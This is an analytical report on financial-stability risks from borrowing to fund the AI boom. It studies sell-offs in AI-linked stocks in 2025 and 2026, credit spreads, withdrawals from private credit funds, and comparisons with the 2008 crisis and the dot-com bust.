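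These deals move losses out of the banks, but the fund may have borrowed part of its $1 billion from another bank, which then carries some of the risk that the first bank paid to get rid of. The protection may also run out before the loans do. A bank that needs to renew it during an AI slump might find that nobody will sell it at a reasonable price, and would then need more capital in the middle of the slump. The ECB devoted a separate study in its November review to banks' reliance on these protection sellers.

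Non-banks have weaker defences than banks. Investment funds in the euro area face rising leverage and withdrawals, which the ECB says could leave them short of cash. Rules that protect the financial system as a whole are less developed for non-banks than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). A central bank can lend to a solvent bank overnight, but most credit funds have no such arrangement and would have to ask their banks for a loan.

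### What supervisors cannot see

Supervisors know most about the large banks, which send the Fed details of their individual corporate loans and go through a stress test every year, but they can still misidentify the borrowers. The Fed sorts borrowers by industry code and by matching their names. When it bought better information from data firms, it found that it had been counting many private equity and private credit funds under other headings. The total for these funds at the end of 2025 rose by $261 billion to about $650 billion, so the old method had missed about 40%.

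Supervisors know much less about the funds' own loans. A bank knows which credit funds it has lent to, and each fund knows which developers it has lent to, but no American authority combines this information. The Fed oversees the largest banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees funds and their managers, and each state oversees its own insurers. A bank could lose money on one failing data centre through a construction loan, a loan to a credit fund and a loan to a hedge fund that had bought the developer's shares, without the data showing that all three loans carried the same risk.

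The Fed's figures on hedge fund leverage, which come from the funds' reports to the SEC, are also about two quarters late, so its May 2026 report covered leverage only up to September 2025. At that pace, the public will have to wait until mid-2027 to see how much hedge funds borrowed during the sell-off that began in October 2026. Private investment firms like Archegos, which manage one family's money, do not have to file these reports.

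Barr argues that this ignorance is itself dangerous because it "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Suppose twenty funds each borrow $1 billion overnight, and one of them has lost everything on a failed data centre. If lenders know which one, they refuse to renew its loan and keep lending to the other nineteen. If they don't know, each fund has a 5% chance, as far as they can tell, of being the bad one. No overnight lender will take that risk for a few hundredths of a percent in interest, so all twenty funds lose their funding. The loss is $1 billion either way, but when lenders don't know which fund failed, the funds have to find $20 billion by the next morning.

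One objection is that secrecy sometimes keeps markets calm, as Dang and colleagues describe in short-term debt markets. Publishing every fund's AI loans during a panic might speed up the run on the weakest funds. Barr's argument therefore supports collecting the information now, while lenders are still relaxed, more than it supports releasing it all in a crisis.

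## Sell-offs in 2025 and 2026: what spread and what did not

Share prices, bond yields and credit spreads are visible the same day, unlike hedge funds' borrowing, so each sharp fall in AI-linked stocks since January 2025 can serve as a rough test of contagion. The damage spread if shares in unrelated companies also fell, sound firms found it harder to borrow, or investors pulled money out of funds.

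### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved prices. The researcher picks the day on which investors learned the news. She then works out, from a normal period such as the previous 120 trading days, how the market in question usually moves when a benchmark moves. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that this usual relationship does not explain:

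AR = R − (a + bM)

R is the market's return, M is the benchmark's return, and a and b are the values that best fitted the normal period. The researcher divides AR by its typical size in that period. A result above 2 or below −2 occurs by chance on about one day in twenty.

Suppose that Seoul's Kospi index usually moves by 0.5% on the day after a 1% move in the S&P 500, with a typical error of 1.2%. On 20 November 2025 the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, so the Kospi should have fallen 0.8% the next day. It actually fell 3.8%. The abnormal return was −3%, or 2.5 typical errors, which most researchers would count as a real effect. (Seoul's reaction comes a day late because its exchange closes before New York's opens.)

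The answer depends on which period is chosen as normal. If the typical error had been 3%, as it might be in a year as turbulent as 2026, the same fall would look ordinary. Forbes and Rigobon's correction for correlations addresses a similar problem.

The date to study can also be hard to choose. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025 that did about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model and had apparently cost far less to train. American share prices hardly reacted until Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had climbed to the top of Apple's download chart, so a study that used the release date would have found almost no effect.

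The benchmark was a problem that day too. Nvidia fell 17% and lost about $590 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss of market value for any company. It made up about 6.5% of the S&P 500, so its fall accounts for roughly 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points that the index lost. Measuring Nvidia against the S&P 500 would have partly compared it with itself. The Dow Jones index, in which Nvidia counts for much less, rose 0.7%.

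### Five falls

The table compares the DeepSeek shock with four later falls.

| | 27 Jan 2025 | 20 Nov 2025 | 5 Nov 2026 | 12 Nov 2026 | 20 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main news | DeepSeek's cheap model | Doubts about AI spending | Democrats' midterm victory | Nvidia's chief executive resigns | Doubts about the AI boom |
| Nvidia | −17% | −3% | about −9% | −4% | −14% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.6% | −4.4% | −0.4% | −3.7% |
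| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | −2.2% | −5.5% | −0.4% | −5.3% |
| Seoul, next session | −0.8% | −3.8% | −6.0% | −1.0% | over −3% |
| Tokyo, next day | −1.4% | −2.4% | about −5% in the morning | +0.5% | holiday |
| Recovery of that day's loss | S&P 500: 13 trading days | S&P 500: 2 trading days | Nasdaq: about 60% by 13 Nov | S&P 500 still lower on 4 Dec | S&P 500: within 2 trading days |

The DeepSeek sell-off also hit companies that investors had bought for the same reason as Nvidia. Shares in Vistra, a power company that hoped to supply data centres, fell 28%. Most of the market was unharmed. Investors had feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips, but that soon looked wrong. A week later, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, far more than the year before.

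The fall in US stocks on 20 November 2025 had no clear trigger. Nvidia had published strong results the evening before, and the S&P 500 rose almost 2% in the morning before falling. The good results probably didn't cause the fall, so an event study of them would be misleading. Investors were already worried about high valuations and borrowing by AI companies, and had begun to doubt that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in December. The index lost 5.1% from its October peak and was back at a record by 11 December.

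The November 2026 election result was clearer news, and worse for the industry. New limits on data centres would reduce orders for chips, electricity and equipment at the same time. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that UBS analysts thought pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell 12.2% on 5 November, and companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion in value.

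Nvidia probably accounted for only about an eighth of the S&P 500's fall that day, compared with about three-quarters on the day of the DeepSeek shock. But the selling was still selective. By late morning AMD had dropped 15.9%, while roughly two in five S&P 500 companies were rising, according to the Associated Press's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet, which have other businesses to rely on, lost only 2% to 3%.

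Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November is a useful comparison because it concerned one company rather than demand for AI. Nvidia fell more than 12% in early trading, a loss of about $500 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), but recovered most of that during the day. AMD, its main rival, rose 5.9%. If Nvidia's shareholders had needed cash in a hurry, they would probably have sold AMD too, so investors seem to have moved money from one chipmaker to another.

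A longer window gives a different impression. The S&P 500 fell on each of the six trading days from 12 to 19 November, its longest losing streak since 2024. Huang's departure probably does not explain all of that, since Nvidia's quarterly results and Anthropic's share sale came in the same period. A longer window can catch a slow reaction, but it also picks up other news. His surprise return on 23 November is no better a test. The S&P 500 gained 4.2% in two days, far more than it had lost on the day he left, but it had just had its worst week in a long time and was likely to rebound anyway.

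### When the selling reached other American companies

The falls of 19 and 20 November 2026 are the best evidence that sell-offs spread within the United States. More than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell on 19 November, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies with little direct stake in AI, lost 2.2%, slightly more than the S&P 500. It lost another 2.8% the next day, when Nvidia fell 14% and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, its second-worst day of the month, according to Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The French bank BNP Paribas described "panic selling", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*.

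Forced selling would produce this pattern, because a fund that has lost money on chipmakers sells whatever it can, but so would fear of a recession. The rebound slightly favors forced selling. By 25 November the Russell 2000 had regained more than 90% of what it lost in the two falls, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), and fears about the economy seldom vanish in three trading days. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, also thought that investors who trade quickly with borrowed money had sold so many technology stocks that they would be "forced to chase back in", according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). But that is one manager's impression, and the rebound began on the day Huang returned, which may explain much of it.

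The selling had narrowed again by 4 December. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day, but more of its companies rose than fell, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Shares in the homebuilders Lennar and D.R. Horton rose because weak jobs figures had made lower mortgage rates more likely. A retreat from AI can help some companies, at least if investors expect it to bring interest rates down.

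### Seoul, Tokyo, Taipei and Europe

Losses spread easily across borders, but mostly to stock markets that depend on chips. The Kospi had the largest falls. On 6 November 2026, SK Hynix lost 10.4% and Samsung 6.4%, according to *Black Friday* (Park, 2026). The index was down more than 8% that morning, which triggered a 20-minute trading halt. Taipei lost 3.6% the day after the November 2025 fall, but rose 1.4% after Huang resigned.

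European indices hardly moved. The Stoxx 600, which covers large companies across Europe, fell about 0.1% on the day of the DeepSeek shock and 0.3% on 21 November 2025. London lost 0.1% on 5 November 2026, even though the Bank of England raised interest rates that day. That last figure understates the effect, because London closes at 11:30 a.m. New York time, before the worst of the American selling. After Huang's resignation, the German, French and British indices each slipped 0.1%, according to ABC News' *World shares log modest losses as investors assess impact on AI sector* (2026).

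Contagion in the strict sense would mean that the link between New York and Seoul grew stronger in bad times. As a crude check, we can divide each fall in Seoul in the table by the fall in the S&P 500 the day before. The ratio is 0.5 for the DeepSeek shock, 2.4 for November 2025, 1.4 for 5 November 2026, 2.5 for the resignation and a little under 1 for 20 November 2026. It does not rise with the size of the American fall. But Seoul had already lost 5.3% on 5 November before New York opened, after a first round of selling in chip stocks the previous day. Including that loss raises the 1.4 to about 2.5. The ratios show a strong link and no clear sign that it changed, but there are only five cases and the results depend heavily on which hours are included.

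The fall in Korean shares was also partly separate from the one in New York. Lee (2026) reports in *Black Thursday* that the Kospi fell 7.57% on 15 October 2026, to about 40% below its June peak. Korean shares had lost more than 1,100 trillion won in seven sessions, which implies that the index was already roughly a quarter below its peak on 6 October, when American shares were at their record. Trading in Seoul had stopped twice during an earlier AI sell-off in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul*. So AI-linked stocks can slump in Korea while American shares are still at a record.

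Foreign investors sold 3.6 trillion won of Korean shares on 15 October, and the market lost nearly 400 trillion won. Their sales were less than 1% of the loss. It doesn't take a mass withdrawal to bring prices down this far if few people want to buy, and most of the loss falls on owners who did not trade that day. The authorities held an emergency meeting. By 23 November the index was nearly half below its record, and calls for government support were growing, according to International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). (A "sidecar" briefly suspends computerised trading in Seoul after a sharp move in futures.)

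SoftBank links Tokyo's stock market to the AI labs more directly than any chipmaker does, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and has borrowed to pay for it. Its shares lost 5.1% after Huang resigned. On 4 December they were up 15% when news came that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, and they closed down 7%, a fall of 19% from the day's high.

### Government bonds and credit spreads

Government bonds offset some of the losses on shares on some of these days and added to losses on others. On 5 November 2026, the yield on ten-year American bonds had fallen from 4.90% to 4.84% by late morning as investors looked for somewhere safe, which raised bond prices slightly. A saver with 60% in shares and 40% in such bonds would have lost about 2.6% on the shares that day and gained back about 0.2% on the bonds. In mid-October, high inflation figures first pushed the yield above 5.3%, and shares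 then fell because borrowing had become more expensive. Bonds could not offset that loss because their prices were falling too.

Credit spreads are a better measure of whether share losses reached lenders. Between the record high and late November, the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%, but spreads for companies with investment-grade ratings rose by only 11 basis points (0.11 percentage points), according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). A company borrowing $1 billion would pay an extra $1.1 million a year, which is too little to make it cancel a factory.

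The weakest companies were in much more trouble. Those rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had to pay over 12 percentage points more than the government to borrow. With government yields around 5%, a firm refinancing $500 million of debt at that rate would pay about $85 million a year in interest, which few such firms could manage for long. But high interest rates hurt weak borrowers whether or not AI disappoints, so the sell-off was not the only cause of their trouble.

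AI companies also began to pay more than others to borrow. The price of five-year insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record on 5 November. New AI-related bonds carried an average extra yield of about 0.18 percentage points that month to attract buyers, compared with less than 0.07 for other large deals, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后* (2026), a Chinese report on research by Goldman Sachs. On a $25 billion bond, the difference comes to about $28 million a year. That would be a small expense for Microsoft, which had just sold that much in its first dollar bond since 2017.

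At least part of the trouble spread from credit to shares, the opposite of what most warnings about a crash describe. The same research found that on 4 November, the day before the largest fall in shares, investment-grade spreads were already within 4 basis points of their March high. The hyperscalers had sold $67 billion of bonds in a single week, partly because their spending had overtaken the cash their businesses brought in and partly to borrow for 2027 while they still could. This was more AI debt than investors wanted. Associated Press' *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026) also attributes the S&P 500's worst day since July, on 22 October, partly to worries about the cost of financing data centres.

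Lending to strong companies continued. Credit became more expensive for AI firms and very expensive for the weakest borrowers, but it was still available.

### Withdrawals from private credit funds

The clearest strain in funding markets in 2026 came from private credit funds that sell to ordinary savers, and it began months before the autumn sell-off. Early in the year, investors in a large lending fund run by BlackRock's HPS business asked to withdraw about 9% of the fund, which paid out 5%, its usual quarterly limit. Blackstone fully met requests to withdraw about 8% of its largest private credit fund, partly with money from the firm and its employees. Investors in a Blue Owl fund that lends mainly to technology companies asked to withdraw about 40%, and that fund also paid out 5%.

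When a fund limits withdrawals to 5% a quarter, it can pay departing investors with repayments from its borrowers instead of selling loans at a bad price. If investors who own 40% of the fund want to leave, and nobody else asks to leave or changes their mind, the last of them will be out after two and a half years. The limit also leads investors to request more than they want. Someone who wants $10,000 and expects to get half of what she asks for will ask for $20,000. The requests to withdraw 40% of Blue Owl's fund therefore probably overstate how much investors wanted to withdraw.

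AI caused a good part of the withdrawals from private lending funds, because savers feared that its success would hurt the software companies that borrow from them. The bankruptcies of First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with poor credit, had also made people nervous about private lending in the autumn of 2025. Neither bankruptcy had anything to do with AI. The withdrawals show that savers will rush to leave such funds on bad news about borrowers, but we can't tell from them what an AI slowdown would do, since it might ease the fears about software.

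The limits stayed in place after the spring, and in the autumn more money was still leaving these funds than coming in, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. That report used data only up to 28 October (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*). The effect of November's falls on these funds will appear only when they report on the fourth quarter.

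### Why short falls say little about a long one

All five falls happened while AI companies were still placing orders and paying their bills. After the DeepSeek shock, the hyperscalers raised their spending plans, and in the autumn of 2026 Amazon's cloud division was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Shareholders disagreed about the future, but no large lender had yet lost much money. A slowdown that cut orders would test the links between tenants, developers and banks, which the five falls barely affected.

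Debt also takes time to cause trouble. Suppose a specialist cloud firm has $6 billion in cash, spends $3 billion a year more than it earns, and must repay a $4 billion loan in 18 months. If its shares halve for six weeks and then recover, it has used about $350 million of its cash, and the damage need not spread beyond the stock market. If investors won't provide new money for the full 18 months, it has only $1.5 billion left when the loan is due. For the first six weeks, the two slumps look the same in share prices and probably in credit spreads.

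Quick recoveries may make the next fall more dangerous. Investors who bought Nvidia after the DeepSeek shock did very well if they held on until the summer of 2026, and some will have concluded that they should buy after every fall, with borrowed money if possible. Their buying limits the damage as long as prices recover. If prices keep falling, these investors will lose money, their lenders will ask for more collateral, and the buying that ended earlier falls will stop.

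The autumn 2026 sell-off has already lasted longer than the previous ones. By 4 December the S&P 500 had recovered about 43% of what it lost between 6 October and 20 November, and the Nasdaq about a third. After two months, we can rule out the immediate collapse that follows when many funds run out of cash at once, but most loans have not yet fallen due.

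## History: the comparison with 2008 and the dot-com crash

In August 2007 BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. American share prices rose to a record that October, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers did not fail until September 2008. The first two months of a sell-off are therefore a poor guide to how a credit problem will end. The busts of 2000–02 and 2007–09 are better guides because they have run their full course.

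### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

In 2006 Americans with poor credit records owed about $1.5 trillion on subprime mortgages. Many of these loans charged a low interest rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers planned to take out a new mortgage before the rate went up, but lenders would agree only if the house had gained value. House prices stopped rising in 2006, defaults began to climb, and by 2012 prices had fallen about 27%.

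Banks had pooled the mortgages and sold slices of the pools to investors. The rating agencies gave the senior slices their top grade, AAA, because the owners of the lower slices would take the first losses. The middle, or mezzanine, slices were harder to sell, so banks collected them from many pools, cut that collection into slices again, and got AAA ratings for most of it.

This worked only if the pools did not all go bad at once. A bank might combine a hundred mezzanine slices, each of which bears its pool's losses between 5% and 10%, sell the bottom quarter to investors who accept the first losses, and get an AAA rating for the rest. If only ten pools do badly, the AAA investors lose nothing. But if every pool loses 7.5%, each mezzanine slice loses half its value, the bottom quarter is worthless, and the AAA investors lose a third of their money. If every pool loses 10%, they lose all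 of it.

American house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s, and the credit rating agencies gave too little weight to the chance that they would. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that the agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities they had rated triple-A in 2006.

### Citigroup's vehicles

Some of the trouble began in structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which owned hardly any subprime debt. Banks set up these companies to borrow for short periods, buy longer-term securities that paid more, and keep the difference. A bank managed its SIV for a fee but left it out of its own accounts.

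Citigroup ran seven structured investment vehicles. A December 2007 fact sheet (Citigroup 2007) shows that they had $62 billion of assets, including $13 billion of cash. The top rating applied to 54% of the assets, and nearly all the rest had the next one down. The vehicles had no direct holdings of subprime mortgages and only about $51 million of indirect ones. But their assets had an average of 3.7 years left to run, while their debts fell due in about nine months on average. Those debts included $10 billion of commercial paper (short-term IOUs sold to investors), which ran for an average of 2.4 months, and $48 billion of notes, which ran for about ten. The junior notes, which would take the first losses, were worth only $2.5 billion, so a 4% fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out the junior notes.

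A structured investment vehicle (SIV) survives only if it can keep borrowing, as the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, explained at the time. Once lenders became suspicious of anything resembling a mortgage security, SIVs had to sell assets to repay them. According to *Citi bails out struggling SIVs*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, the non-cash assets of Citigroup's SIVs shrank from $87 billion in August 2007 to $49 billion in December. Citigroup had already had to buy $10 billion of their commercial paper because nobody else would.

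On 3 December Moody's said it was preparing to cut its ratings on $105 billion of SIV debt, according to The New York Sun's *Citigroup To Bail Out Its Seven SIVs*. Ten days later Citigroup announced that it would take the $49 billion in its SIVs onto its own books, as HSBC and the German bank WestLB had already done with theirs. Moody's then downgraded Citigroup. The bank also took on about $25 billion of assets from another set of vehicles that month, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008). In that case it had promised in advance to buy the vehicles' paper if other investors stopped.

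In total, Citigroup took on about $74 billion of assets, when it already had $2.2 trillion of assets and roughly $113 billion of shareholders' equity. It needed capital to support the added assets while its own mortgage losses were using capital up, although it did not lose the $74 billion.

Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez studied the wider group of bank-sponsored vehicles in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (2013). Outside investors suffered defaults on only about 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007. Banks bore most of the other losses because they had guaranteed the commercial paper, and they had set aside far less capital for those guarantees than the rules would have required if they had held the assets directly.

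### The run and the rescue

Securities dealers financed much of their business with repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back the next day, or soon after, at a slightly higher price. The haircut is the share of the bond's value that the lender won't lend against. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012) that the average haircut on mortgage and other packaged securities rose from about zero in early 2007 to more than 40% in late 2008. A dealer that had once borrowed the full value of $100 billion of these securities would have had to find over $40 billion elsewhere.

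Economists still disagree about how much this run mattered. *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), by Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov, used the records of money market funds and other cash lenders and found that they had financed few private mortgage securities through repo to begin with. The fall in commercial paper was much larger. But the paper also found that the repo cuts fell heavily on a few big dealers that depended on this funding. Both accounts fit the failure of Bear Stearns, an investment bank whose cash and easily sold assets dropped from $18 billion to $2 billion within four days in March 2008. JPMorgan bought it with the Federal Reserve's help.

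On 10 September 2008 Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11%, well above the regulatory minimum. It found no buyer, and on 15 September it filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, announced that its shares, which savers treated as cash worth exactly a dollar, were worth 97 cents. Only a little over 1% of its assets were Lehman debt. Within days investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds, and the funds stopped buying the short-term debt that banks and ordinary companies sold to pay their bills.

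After declining to rescue Lehman, the government guaranteed money market funds and put about $245 billion of new capital into banks, including $45 billion into Citigroup. It also guaranteed about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets and lent to the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against mortgage losses. Even so, the American economy shrank by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

### The dot-com and telecom bust

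The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the companies in it lost about $5 trillion in market value, or half of annual US national income at the time. The S&P 500 fell 49%, but no large bank failed.

The dot-com crash involved plenty of bad debt. Telecom companies had sold about $600 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001, largely to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Equipment makers lent their customers money to buy the equipment, and Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised up to $8.1 billion. Some network companies, including Global Crossing and Qwest, also sold each other capacity and recorded the sales as revenue. These arrangements are a closer precedent for today's circular deals than anything in 2008. When customers went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost both their orders and the money they had lent.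 WorldCom, which failed in July 2002 with more than $100 billion of reported assets, was the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman. Companies around the world defaulted on a record of about $160 billion of bonds that year, and telecom firms accounted for about half.

Those losses were comparable to the subprime losses that banks reported in the first months of their crisis. But most of the owners were bond funds, insurers and pension funds that had bought long-dated bonds with their clients' money. They could not demand repayment early, and few had borrowed overnight against the bonds. Only 15 American banks failed in 2001 and 2002, all fairly small, and the banking industry made a record profit in 2002.

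Insurers in Europe had a harder time during the dot-com crash. British life insurers sold shares into the falling market to meet solvency rules until the regulator relaxed them, and Mannheimer Leben, a German life insurer, failed in 2003. Institutions whose customers leave their money in for years can also be forced to sell if solvency rules value their assets at current market prices.

The American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and output barely fell. That was partly luck and partly policy. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within the year, and the government, which had been running a surplus, cut taxes. House prices kept rising, and families borrowed against their homes and spent the money. Some economists think the low rates helped inflate the housing bubble. Even with the rate cuts, tax cuts and borrowing, employment took about four years to return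 to its early 2001 level.

### What two long-run studies found

The dot-com crash and 2008 are only two cases. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied many more in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), using records of share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 rich countries since 1870. They counted a boom as a bubble if prices rose more than one standard deviation above their long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They then compared recessions that followed a bubble with recessions that did not, tracking output per person for five years after the economy peaked.

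Bubbles that formed without a credit boom did little lasting damage. In the decades after the Second World War, recessions that followed a share bubble with fast credit growth left output per person roughly 4% lower after five years than ordinary recessions did. For housing bubbles with fast credit growth, the gap was roughly 8%. Credit growth also made a banking crisis more likely to accompany the recession, particularly if there was a bubble as well.

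The dot-com crash and 2008 fit this pattern well, but the pattern is harder to apply to a boom in progress. The study counted a boom as a bubble only after prices had fallen, and its trend line used later data. A bigger problem for AI is that the study measured credit by bank loans, while much of the money for data centres comes from bonds and private credit funds. A boom like the present one could therefore look unleveraged on this measure even if borrowing were growing very fast.

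*Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Ahlmann Sørensen, avoids both problems. It covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and, apart from cut-offs based on the whole sample, uses only information that was available beforehand. It measures total business and household debt relative to national income. A country was in the business "red zone" if its growth in business debt over the previous three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its growth in share prices over the same period was in the top third. The household version used household debt and house prices.

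In ordinary times, the chance that a financial crisis would begin within three years was about 7%. It was about 45% in the business red zone, 37% in the household red zone, and 68% for countries in both at once. Roughly two-thirds of the crises came after at least one of these red zones.

American share prices almost certainly meet the test now. The S&P 500 was about 60% higher on 4 December 2026 than three years before, or at least 40% higher after inflation. Business debt probably doesn't meet the test. The AI debt that the Federal Reserve counts is about $1.1 trillion, or between 3% and 4% of national income. If other companies' debt has grown in line with the economy, total business debt has risen by no more than that share of national income in three years. Spanish companies' debt rose by more than 20% of national income in the three years before 2008. But AI companies sold over $680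 billion of debt in the first ten months of 2026. Three years at that pace would add more than 6% of national income, which might well be enough for a red-zone reading if share prices recovered.

A 45% chance means that more than half the warnings were not followed by a crisis within three years. In 2000, for example, the United States had soaring share prices and fast-growing business debt, but no banking crisis followed.

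### The ECB's list of likenesses to 2008

Six ECB economists made their own comparison in a box in the November 2026 review. According to Lichtenberg, they see five similarities to the years before 2008: debt-like commitments kept out of the accounts, circular financing, credit ratings that investors may distrust, loans that will outlast the equipment they finance, and growing leverage at non-bank lenders.

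The off-balance-sheet commitments are the most obvious of these. The ECB's bad scenario for Hyperion-style deals resembles December 2007, when Citigroup took assets back onto its balance sheet. But Citigroup had about $19 of assets for each dollar of equity, and its lenders could withdraw their money within months. Meta or Microsoft would be taking back buildings they had promised to rent, and they have large yearly incomes to pay for them and bonds that mostly fall due years from now. Oracle is in a weaker position, and smaller cloud firms have no such income.

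The ECB is more cautious on ratings than the inquiry commission, which called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Doubt about ratings is already visible in prices. Insuring Oracle's debt against default costs about 3% of the insured amount per year, roughly four times what it cost a year earlier, according to *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026). If lenders would recover 40% after a default, a 3% premium corresponds to a 5% chance of default each year (3 divided by 0.6). Companies rated BBB, as Oracle was in 2025, have historically defaulted at a rate of about 0.2% a year. The premium also includes the sellers' profit and compensation for risk, so they expect a default rate below 5%, but the gap is still wide.

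The comparison with 2008 is weakest for loans that outlast the chips securing them. Citigroup's investment vehicles had the opposite problem. Their debts fell due years before their assets paid out, which exposed them to runs. With a loan that outlasts its chips, lenders can't pull their money out early, and any loss appears only when the borrower has to replace the chips or refinance.

In its May 2026 review, the ECB compared American private credit, which is lending outside the banks, with subprime mortgages. Private credit totaled about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2006. Relative to the economy, it was less than half the size, at 4.7% of national income compared with 10.9%.

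The ECB gave several reasons for reassurance besides size. Private credit funds borrow little, with average debt of around 30% to 40%, and most of their money is tied up for years. Euro area banks have less exposure to these funds than they once had to American subprime markets, and they are mostly first in line for repayment. They also have more capital and cash than in 2007. But the ECB cautioned that a fund's borrowing comes on top of borrowing by the companies it lends to and sometimes by its investors, so the fund's own figure understates the total. It also noted market estimates suggesting that private credit could supply up to 30%, or $900 billion, of the $3 trillion that data centres may need over the next few years. Adding $900 billion to the 2024 total would bring private credit to about 7% of today's national income, two-thirds of subprime's share.

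### Nervous lenders

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, compares the AI build-out with the house building of the 2000s rather than with the securities that banks made from the mortgages. Without those securities, he argues, the end of the housing boom would have caused a nasty drop in construction but no financial crisis. The firms that held the risky assets at that time had borrowed 30 or 40 times their own capital or more, whereas the funds that provide much of today's private credit owe about a dollar for each dollar of equity. Household debt has also fallen from 98% of national income in 2008 to 66%, and repayments take 11% of household income, down from 16%.

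He is optimistic mainly because everyone is worried. Crises start in assets that people believe to be safe, and lenders clearly don't believe the weaker AI firms are safe. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds paid 9.6% when the company sold them and now yield about 15%. Insurance against a CoreWeave default costs about 12% a year, which implies a 20% yearly chance of default by the same arithmetic as for Oracle.

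This is a good argument about new loans but a weaker one about existing loans, because the people who lent to CoreWeave at 9.6% were evidently less nervous than lenders are today. If their bond has five years left, it is now worth about 82 cents on the dollar. Lenders were also nervous in August 2007, and their nervousness brought down the vehicles. Nervousness protects lenders who have not yet lent, but it can ruin borrowers who have to renew their loans. Fewer borrowers have to renew within a week now than in 2007.

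Furman's argument also depends on knowing where the complacent investors are, and Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian at Berkeley, thinks nobody knows. In *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), he writes that private credit firms used to keep their loans but increasingly pool them in special-purpose vehicles and sell slices of the pools. He says we can't judge the danger without knowing how risky the mezzanine slices are and who owns them, and we know neither. He agrees with Furman that a fall in AI share prices need not cause a crisis, because banks and insurers own few of the shares.

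Eichengreen is more worried about insurers that belong to private credit groups. If such an insurer failed, its parent might put in new money. Otherwise, American state guarantee funds would have to pay, and they raise their money from healthy insurers. That works well for one failure, but if many insurers had made the same bad loans, few healthy ones would be left to pay, and the federal government might have to step in, as it did for AIG.

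Slok takes the opposite view about insurers, citing research in which they act as "safe hands", buying when others sell. Europe's experience in 2002 suggests that whether they buy depends on how much capital they have left when prices are low.

### The three episodes side by side

The percentages in the table are shares of American national income, with the figures for 2026 based on an economy of about $32 trillion.

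| | 2007–08 | 2000–02 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Subprime mortgages: $1.5 trillion, 10.9% | Telecom bonds sold in 1996–2001: about $600 billion, 6% | AI debt: over $1.1 trillion, 3% to 4% |
| Obligations outside the accounts | Banks' vehicles and promises to fund them | Few by comparison; some hidden by fraud | Leases, supply contracts and guarantees: over $3 trillion, about 9% |
| Ratings | AAA on most mortgage securities | Mixed; WorldCom kept an investment-grade rating until ten weeks before it failed | AA- or better for several hyperscalers, which investors have begun to question |
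| Loan and funding terms | Overnight to a few months, for assets lasting years | Mostly bonds lasting years | Mostly bonds and loans lasting years, for chips lasting four to six |
| Main holders | Banks, dealers, money market funds, AIG | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds, some banks | Insurers, pension funds, bond and private credit funds, and the banks that lend to them |
| Large banks' common equity | About 5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 | Enough that only 15 banks failed | About 13% at the end of 2025 |
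| Collateral | Houses, which lost about 27% of their value | Fibre-optic cable, long-lasting but mostly unused | Chips, buildings and power connections |
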